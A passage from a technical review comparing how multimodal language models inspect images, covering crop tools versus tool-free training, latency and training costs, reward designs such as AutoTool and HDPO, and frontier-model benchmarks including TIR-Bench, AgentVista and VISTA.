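The last column applies when the server doesn't cache its intermediate results between turns and so reprocesses the whole context each time. Even with caching, four crops add 7.0 seconds, 6.4 of which the model spends generating text.

Using a larger pixel budget can therefore be faster than cropping. The 4K street photo from the first section takes 1,222 or 10,549 tokens under Qwen2.5-VL's two budgets. At the speeds above, one pass with the larger version takes 3.05 seconds, while the smaller version plus one crop takes 3.87 seconds. The larger version needs more memory, though, and its processing time may grow faster than its token count.

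Internal perception saves time only if the model doesn't write much more text. The main text of *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* claims that MoCA is more efficient than tool use but gives no latency or token figures. MoCA's length penalty begins at about 800 tokens of perception text. Writing that much would take 16 seconds in this example, longer than the rollout with four crops.

### Published timings

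Three of the tool-free methods have a speed comparison. The papers express the time saved in two forms, so the table gives each figure in both.

| Method | Compared with | Times faster | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2S | "Tool-augmented execution" | 3.6 | 72% |
| ZwZ | Tool-using models, including Qwen3-VL with its official tool | About 10 | About 90% |
| BEE | DeepEyes, at a resolution of 8192 | Up to 7.2 | Up to 86.2% |

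The three methods can't be ranked from these figures because the baselines differ. *Tool-to-Self* states its figure in the introduction, but the main text doesn't give the underlying timings or name the baseline model. The team ran its evaluations on four Nvidia GH200 GPUs. T2S still writes tool requests, so some of the loop's overhead remains. Disabling the tools and removing the tool instructions from the prompt lowered average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms.

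Wei and colleagues measured the average time per question on ZoomBench but plotted it against accuracy from four other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found BEE faster than DeepEyes, Thyme and a latent-reasoning model at every resolution they tried, and the largest time saving was 86.2%.

Savings of this size are hard to explain by tool calls alone. DeepEyes makes about one call per question, and in the example above a single crop makes an answer 1.7 times slower, not seven times. Longer answers or slower serving software probably account for part of the difference. If so, a developer could save some of that time without removing the tool.

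In their audit of six models, Wang and colleagues say that tool use takes far more tokens than direct answering, but they show the token counts only in a plot. Their call counts allow an estimate of how many calls each additional right answer took. On HR-Bench 4K, which they ran as 800 test items, Mini-o3 made 2,398 calls that could be scored, and the tool raised its accuracy by 4.8 points, or about 38 items. That is roughly 62 calls for each additional right answer, compared with about 26 for Qwen3-VL-8B. DeepEyes made 769 calls, and its accuracy was 1.4 points lower with the tool. On V*, all 20 of Mini-o3's rollouts that reached the 12-call limit failed.

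### What it costs to train the tool away

Training a model to answer from one look often takes a lot of computation. For the ZwZ training set, teacher models with 108 and 235 billion parameters generated eight answers to each of the 74,000 questions. That is at least 592,000 answers, not counting those for questions that Wei and colleagues discarded.

T2S also relies on a 235-billion-parameter teacher, and its reinforcement learning took 307,200 rollouts (600 steps of 512). Withholding a tool's result from the model doesn't reduce the work done in training, because the tool still has to run in the background. The amount of data ranges from Vision-OPD's 6,200 questions to BEE's 320,000 supervised examples.

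Tool-using models also take a lot of compute to train. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind MED, reports that training DeepEyes took 44.9 hours. If the team used the same hardware as for its own model, the total was 449 GPU-hours, with eight H200 GPUs for training and two more for a 72-billion-parameter model that scored the answers.

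Such training saves GPU time overall only if the model answers enough questions. Suppose the training takes 449 GPU-hours and removes one crop per question, saving 1.75 seconds each time, as in the example. If a GPU handled one question at a time, the time saved would equal the training time after about 920,000 questions. Real servers process many questions at once, so each second saved on a question frees less GPU time, and the break-even point is higher.

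### AutoTool: choosing a mode first

A developer can also keep the tool and call it less often. The crudest way is to switch it off in a model trained to use it. When Wei and colleagues did this, DeepEyes's average over V*, both HR-Bench versions and MME-RealWorld fell from 74.4% to 72.4%, and Thyme's from 74.0% to 73.4%. Most of DeepEyes's loss came from V* (4.4 points) and HR-Bench 8K (2.7 points). A model that called the tool only where it helps could keep those points while skipping most of the calls.

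AutoTool, the model in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, makes this choice at the start of each answer. It first writes one of two markers, which commit it either to a tool mode, where it may crop, or to a text mode, where it may not. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trains with GRPO on data from the same three sources as DeepEyes. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_{\text{mode}}\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

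$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 0.8 for a correct answer, and bad formatting is penalized by 0.2. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for a correct answer that follows the rules of its mode, which in tool mode means cropping the image. It is −0.5 for a wrong answer after a crop, and 0 otherwise.

The weight $\lambda$ keeps the model out of the learning trap, where it would settle on text mode. If $F$ is the share of rollouts in the batch that chose tool mode, then

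$$\lambda_{\text{on}} = 1.2 + (0.5 - F), \qquad \lambda_{\text{off}} = 1.2 - (0.5 - F)$$

so the less popular mode always pays more. For the last 20 of the 80 training steps, both weights stay at 1.2 and the model can choose freely. With correct formatting, the rewards are:

| Outcome | When 80% of rollouts use tool mode | When the modes are balanced, and in the last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a crop | 1.7 | 2.0 |
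| Right, in text mode | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, with a crop | −0.45 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, in text mode | 0 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues timed AutoTool against DeepEyes. POPE, the last test below, asks whether a named object is in the picture.

| Test | DeepEyes accuracy (%) | AutoTool accuracy (%) | DeepEyes time (min) | AutoTool time (min) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 87.4 | 90.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 26% |
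| HR-Bench 4K | 74.9 | 76.9 | 48.4 | 32.0 | 34% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 71.5 | 74.0 | 53.5 | 33.1 | 38% |
| POPE | 86.0 | 88.9 | 39.5 | 23.7 | 40% |

The abstract's 44.9% is for one of the three parts of POPE. Training time also fell, from 44.9 to 35.8 hours. These savings are much smaller than those for ZwZ and BEE, as expected, since the model still crops on many questions. AutoTool chose tool mode more often on V* and HR-Bench, where targets are small, than on POPE.

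The accuracy gain is modest but appears on all four tests. Text-only GRPO on the same data reached 85.3% on V*. Always cropping added 2.1 points, and choosing when to crop added another 2.7, or about five questions. The balancing matters most, since V* accuracy dropped to 84.3% when the team removed it from the start. The penalty for a wrong answer after a crop added only about one correct answer on V*.

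In the final stage, this reward doesn't favour the faster text mode, because a correct answer earns 2.0 with or without a crop. The model even used tool mode slightly more once the balancing stopped. Most of the time savings therefore probably come from the earlier stage, which kept about half of the rollouts in text mode regardless of what the questions required.

Two of the paper's results don't support its claims. It reports lower error rates in text mode than in tool mode: 10.8% against 13.8% on HR-Bench, 1.6% against 8.4% on V*, and 4.4% against 6.7% on POPE. But each pair adds up to the model's overall error rate on that benchmark, so the figures must be shares of all questions. To tell which mode is more accurate, one would also need to know how often the model used each. The paper also presents a 3-billion-parameter version as evidence that the method transfers, but its scores on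 all three benchmarks match those of the 7-billion-parameter model to the decimal, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

### Act Wisely: comparing only the correct answers

Yan and colleagues reward the model for making fewer calls. Their model, Metis, starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and can run code, including code that crops images, and search for text or images. They argue against simply adding an efficiency bonus to the reward for a correct answer, because the two interfere. If the bonus is large, a wrong answer with no calls can receive as much reward as a right answer with many. If it is small, it has little effect after GRPO normalises the rewards, because the differences between right and wrong answers are much larger.

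The second half of this argument applies only to groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every answer in a group is right, correctness doesn't vary, and dividing by the standard deviation scales even a tiny bonus up to full strength. Ordinary GRPO would then already discourage tool calls on questions the model always gets right, where they are most likely to be wasted.

Their method, HDPO, calculates two advantages for each rollout. The first compares correctness and format across the whole group, as usual. The second compares efficiency among the correct rollouts only. A correct rollout with $T$ calls has an efficiency reward of

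$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

and the program normalises these rewards over the correct rollouts, provided there are at least two. The efficiency part of the loss has a weight of 0.15, against 1 for the accuracy part. Take a group of four rollouts with correct formatting:

| Rollout | Accuracy advantage | Efficiency advantage | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | 0.58 | 1.34 | 0.78 |
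| Right, one call | 0.58 | −0.27 | 0.54 |
| Right, three calls | 0.58 | −1.07 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training still encourages a correct answer that took three calls, but less strongly than one that took none. A wrong answer gets no reward for using fewer calls. Early in training, when few rollouts are correct, the efficiency reward is mostly inactive, so the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to make fewer calls. However, a lucky guess made without a call gets the full efficiency reward, even if the question can't be answered reliably without zooming.

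The training data favor the same behavior. Yan and colleagues removed from the worked examples every question that the base model answered correctly without tools in all eight attempts. For reinforcement learning, they used about 5,000 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

Tool use fell from 98% with ordinary GRPO to 2% with HDPO, in the example that the paper highlights. Accuracy rose at the same time (in percent; CharXiv asks about scientific charts):

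| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| GRPO, no efficiency term | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that cutting needless calls makes the model more accurate. On four of the five tests, HDPO scores higher than ordinary GRPO at every weight, which is decent support. On V* it does so only at 0.15, and by four or five questions. HDPO may instead improve accuracy by giving the model more practice at answering directly. ZwZ-8B, which has the same base model and no tools, exactly matches Metis's scores on V* and HR-Bench 8K. Testing Metis and the GRPO version with their tools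 off would help separate the two explanations. The ablation also lacks a version with a single mixed reward, so it doesn't show that two separate advantages work better than the simpler method they replace.

HDPO counts tool calls, which are only a rough proxy for latency and token use. A model that replaces an 80-token call with 300 tokens of extra reasoning earns a higher efficiency reward but takes longer to answer. The main text of *Act Wisely* reports no latency or token figures, so how much of either HDPO saves is unknown.

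### Handing sub-questions to copies of the model

*Thinking with Images via Self-Calling Agent*, from December 2025, keeps the calls but has them return text instead of image crops. The main model splits a visual question into small sub-questions and passes each to a copy of itself with the same weights. Each copy works in its own context. The main model therefore reasons only in language, and its context doesn't fill up with crops.

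This makes reinforcement learning easier, because the model doesn't have to learn to reason over a mixture of text and returned images. The paper reports an improvement of up to 1.9% on HR-Bench 4K, with about 75% fewer GPU-hours of training than strong baselines. That reduction applies to training. When the model answers a question, each copy still has to process its own input and write its own reply, although a server can run copies in parallel if their sub-questions don't depend on each other.

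## Frontier models with and without image tools

Most of the controlled experiments used open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, because researchers can retrain those and inspect their internals. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outsiders can only change the inputs, the prompt and the tools. They can still compare a model's performance with and without tools, but they cannot run most of the controls that made the small-model results interpretable.

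### o3 and its code interpreter

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and described its new ability as thinking with images. *TIR-BENCH* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains that o3 writes code for an operation such as cropping, flipping or rotating the image, runs it, and continues reasoning from the changed image. Like Thyme, o3 uses an external loop and writes its own operations.

Li and colleagues tested o3 with and without image tools. Their benchmark, TIR-Bench, has 1,215 questions across 13 tasks, including reading instruments, finding small objects, reading rotated text, solving mazes and reassembling jigsaw puzzles. The scores are from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models.

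| Model | Code interpreter | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 46 |
| o3 | No | About 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | No | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 16.0 |
| Random guessing | – | 13.5 |

A gain of 19 points on 1,215 questions is too large to be chance, and it is much larger than what most of the small open models gained from their crop tools. But little of it can come from zooming. Visual search and instrument reading, the two tasks closest to crop-and-zoom, account for only 200 of the questions. Even if the code interpreter had raised accuracy on both by 50 points, the overall score would have risen by only about eight.

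Much of the rest is work that code can do without the model perceiving the image any better. Once the model has converted a maze into a grid, a few lines of code can find the route. Another task asks what proportion of the image an object fills, with wrong options eight percentage points away from the true value. Code can count the pixels, while a person would have to guess. The code interpreter therefore let o3 do calculations and run search algorithms as well as zoom in on the image.

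The questions also favour tools, because Li and colleagues told their annotators to write problems that they judged to need image manipulation. The 19-point gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of photos. The two conditions also ran on different services, Microsoft's Azure for o3 without tools and OpenAI's own service for o3 with the code interpreter, so the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

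Larger models can also be better at searching an image without a tool. On the 120 visual search questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.7%, about the same as guessing, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 48.3%. This is one comparison within one model family, but it suggests that the 7B results may not carry over to much larger models.

A smaller experiment in *TIR-BENCH* is evidence against the ZwZ developers' prediction that training could replace rotation tools as well as cropping tools. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to read rotated text, using either examples that gave only the answer or examples that showed the whole solution, including the rotated image. Training on whole solutions worked much better. However, ZwZ's developers used reinforcement learning, and supervised training on bare answers may be a poor way to teach a model to read text at an angle.

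### Benchmarks that mix image tools with search

Two later benchmarks have more recent scores but are less informative about zooming, because their tasks require much more than inspecting an image. GPT-5's average number of tool-calling turns gives a rough idea of how long the tasks are.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5's average turns | Best score with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Bench | 1,215 | 2.9 | 46 (o3) |
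| VisualToolBench | 1,204 | 4.5 | 27.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| AgentVista | 209 | 12.7 | 27.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, whose images are often imperfect in the way users' photos are, so a model may have to crop, edit or enhance them before it can use them. Of its 1,204 open-ended tasks, 603 take a single exchange with the user and 601 take several, and graders score the answers against detailed rubrics. In October 2025 the best model was GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which passed 18.7% of the tasks. A later version of the paper, for ICLR 2026, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 27.4%. The standard error at this sample size is about 1.3 points, so sampling error doesn't explain the improvement. But both models had tools, so the improvement could have come from better perception, tool use or reasoning.

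The more relevant finding is that OpenAI's models benefited from manipulating images while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Gemini's near-zero average effect could equally mean that it had already internalised what the tools do, that it chose unhelpful operations, or that it ignored the images that came back, as DeepEyes did. Telling these explanations apart would take a crop-swapping test like the one Wang and colleagues ran on open models. The finding is also about a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about Gemini 4.

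*AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines image work with web research. In one example, about a home renovation, the model has to match a floor across several photos, check which room it is in, look up the product online and calculate the cost. Models can search for web pages or images, open pages, and run code that crops or measures pictures, with a limit of 30 turns.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 27.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 24.4%. The difference is six tasks out of 209, which could easily be due to chance. More tool use didn't reliably bring better results. GPT-5.1 averaged 17.1 turns and solved 23.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6.7 turns. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solved 17.7%, though GPT-4.1 averaged 1.7 turns and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 10.0.

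Su and colleagues found that many failures began with the model misidentifying something in the image. It then searched for the wrong thing and built its later steps on that mistake. A misplaced crop can lead to a wrong answer in the same way. Accurate perception on the first look therefore still matters, even when an agent has many tools.

AgentVista would be a poor choice for comparing models with and without tools. It excluded tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve with its tools disabled, and kept only those that needed at least two kinds of tool. Even a model that could see well would be bound to do badly on the remaining tasks without tools, often because it couldn't look up a fact.

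### VISTA: retrieving earlier views

The largest recent gain from letting a commercial model re-examine images comes from video games. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs and carries out its requests. They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets.

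The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people who are new to the game. A completed level earns full credit if the model used as many actions as the human baseline, up to 115% if it used fewer, and partial credit if it used more. Extra credit on one level can make up for wasted actions on another, but no game can score above 100. Later levels count for more. With VISTA, Claude Opus 5.0 completed every game and scored 100, using 57.4% fewer actions than the human players. In the organisers' set-up, it scored 40.68.

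On each turn the model receives a picture of the current state and a list of available actions. The harness keeps every earlier frame in its original form, including the frames of short animations. The model can request any of these frames, an enlarged region of one, or the exact colour values of chosen pixels. It also keeps two files of notes. It plays a move by calling a function.

The jump from 40.68 to 100 doesn't measure the value of looking again, because the organisers' set-up differed in many ways. It supplied each frame as a grid of numbers in text, and it ran Opus at a lower reasoning effort ("high" instead of "xhigh"). Han and colleagues separated some of these changes with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one part of the set-up at a time:

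| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' set-up, frames as text | 13.33 | – |
| Frames as images | 47.32 | +33.99 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 | +4.34 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 | +14.16 |
| Two files of notes | 70.05 | +4.23 |
| Visual memory and inspection | 94.10 | +24.05 |
| Exact pixel values | 99.00 | +4.90 |

Visual memory and inspection added 24 points, the second-largest gain. The largest came from replacing text with pictures that contained the same information, the reverse of what Janjua and colleagues found with depth maps. But the advantage of pictures depended on the rest of the set-up. When Han and colleagues put text grids back into the finished harness, the score stayed about the same, while token use rose from 30.7 million to 71.9 million per game.

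### Why VISTA mostly tests memory

The 24 points include the effects of retrieving old frames and of enlarging parts of a frame, because the harness gained both abilities in the same step. Several details suggest that retrieval mattered more.

The original frames measure only 64 by 64 pixels, and the model receives them enlarged to 512 by 512, so a close-up can't add detail that the first view lacked. It can still spread the same detail over more visual tokens. A 512-pixel frame takes about 308 tokens, so each token covers roughly 13 of the original pixels. In one game, the model enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple marker. This problem is computation-bound, like the white stripes on the shoe.

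This was probably not the main difficulty, because larger images didn't always help. Doubling the width and height quadrupled the tokens per frame without improving performance, and halving them left performance about the same. Only frames of 128 by 128 pixels lowered the score. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model could still zoom in whenever a frame was too small to read, which may have hidden some of the harm from lower resolution.

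Old frames, however, contain information that the current one lacks. After one board reset, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns in a single request and used them to reconstruct the map. A model that cannot retrieve old frames depends on what remains in its context, and the software summarises older material when the context fills up. Halving the context limit to 100,000 tokens lowered VISTA's score by only 0.4 points, which is consistent with the model being able to retrieve what it needed.

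The perfect score isn't strong evidence about vision. Tycho, a system that writes each game's rules as an executable program, also reached 100 with Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Systems of that type usually receive the frames as text. Han and colleagues caution that the games were public before the models came out, so the models may have been trained on them.

A smaller test in *VISTA* is more relevant to zooming. BabyVision consists of puzzles about single, static images, so there are no earlier views to retrieve. On 39 of its questions, about mazes and tangled lines, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.0% with the benchmark's standard set-up and 63.2% with VISTA. The gain of about nine questions is probably real, but the sample is too small to say how large the true effect is. VISTA let the model enlarge regions and also read the exact colour of individual pixels. Colour values can show whether a wall blocks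 a particular spot in a maze, which is closer to measuring the image than to seeing it more clearly. Han and colleagues report no BabyVision score with enlargement alone.

### Glimpse

On 16 October 2026, the Palo Alto start-up Elorian released Glimpse, a model whose main selling point is that it can look at an image repeatedly. *Elorian AI 推首款模型 Glimpse AI 圖像推理突破僅理解限制* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a "visual scratch space" in which Glimpse can return to the source image, crop details and run code while it reasons. Despite the scratch space's internal-sounding name, cropping the source and running code are external operations, so by the definitions used here Glimpse has an external loop, whatever else it does internally.

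Elorian says that Glimpse beats GPT-6 Astra at reasoning about scientific figures and at captioning short videos, even though a small team built it with a few hundred GPUs. If that holds up, it would suggest that specialised training can make up for a lot of scale. But the two models were trained separately, so the comparison has the same weakness as those between DeepEyes and MoCA. Glimpse's advantage might come from its scratch space or from its training data. Scores for Glimpse with the scratch space switched off would help to separate the two, but the news report doesn't include any.

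Each look at an image adds tokens, so a model that looks several times costs more to run. Glimpse costs $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40, about 13 times as much. Glimpse could therefore use many more tokens on a question and still cost less, although this comparison leaves out the user's waiting time.

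Elorian has also published examples of visual mistakes that a closer look might not fix. With Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, it built a benchmark of judgments people make about a scene without much thought. One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. All three also wrongly judged that the chains on a horse-drawn plough were slack.

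Enlarging the chains might help a model see that they are taut. The bookshelf error is harder to explain by a lack of zoom, because the model has to relate the gaps to the width of a book, and a tight crop could remove one or the other. Elorian chose these examples for display, so they are weak evidence of how often the models fail. But they show that three frontier models can consistently make the same mistake about a large, visible part of a picture.

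### What outsiders cannot tell

Anthropic lists vision among the areas in which Claude Fable 5.2 improved. This improvement could have at least four causes: a larger pixel budget, a better encoder, training that taught the language model to extract more from the same tokens, or better use of tools. Outsiders can check the first fairly easily because Anthropic and OpenAI publish their resizing rules, but the others are hard to separate without access to the model.

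A paired score for a commercial model is also hard to interpret without the exact prompt from the no-tool condition, because forbidding a tool can itself lower accuracy, as it did for Qwen3-VL-8B. The pixel budget and reasoning effort in each condition matter too.

It is harder still to find out how much perception a closed model has internalised. A high score without tools could come from training on answers from crops, the method used for ZwZ and Vision-OPD, but it could also come from ordinary reinforcement learning on suitable questions, a larger model or a sharper first view. Ma and colleagues trained second copies of open models without the tool, but nobody outside the companies can do this with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

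Some useful tests need no such access. An outside team can measure a closed model's zooming gap, as Wei and colleagues did for Gemini 3 Flash. If the team supplies its own crop function, it can also swap the crops. VISTA would be convenient for this because its code is public and its harness carries out each request for an old frame. It also works with an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 66.93 on the same games. Researchers could therefore both swap the images and run the training controls that closed models don't allow.
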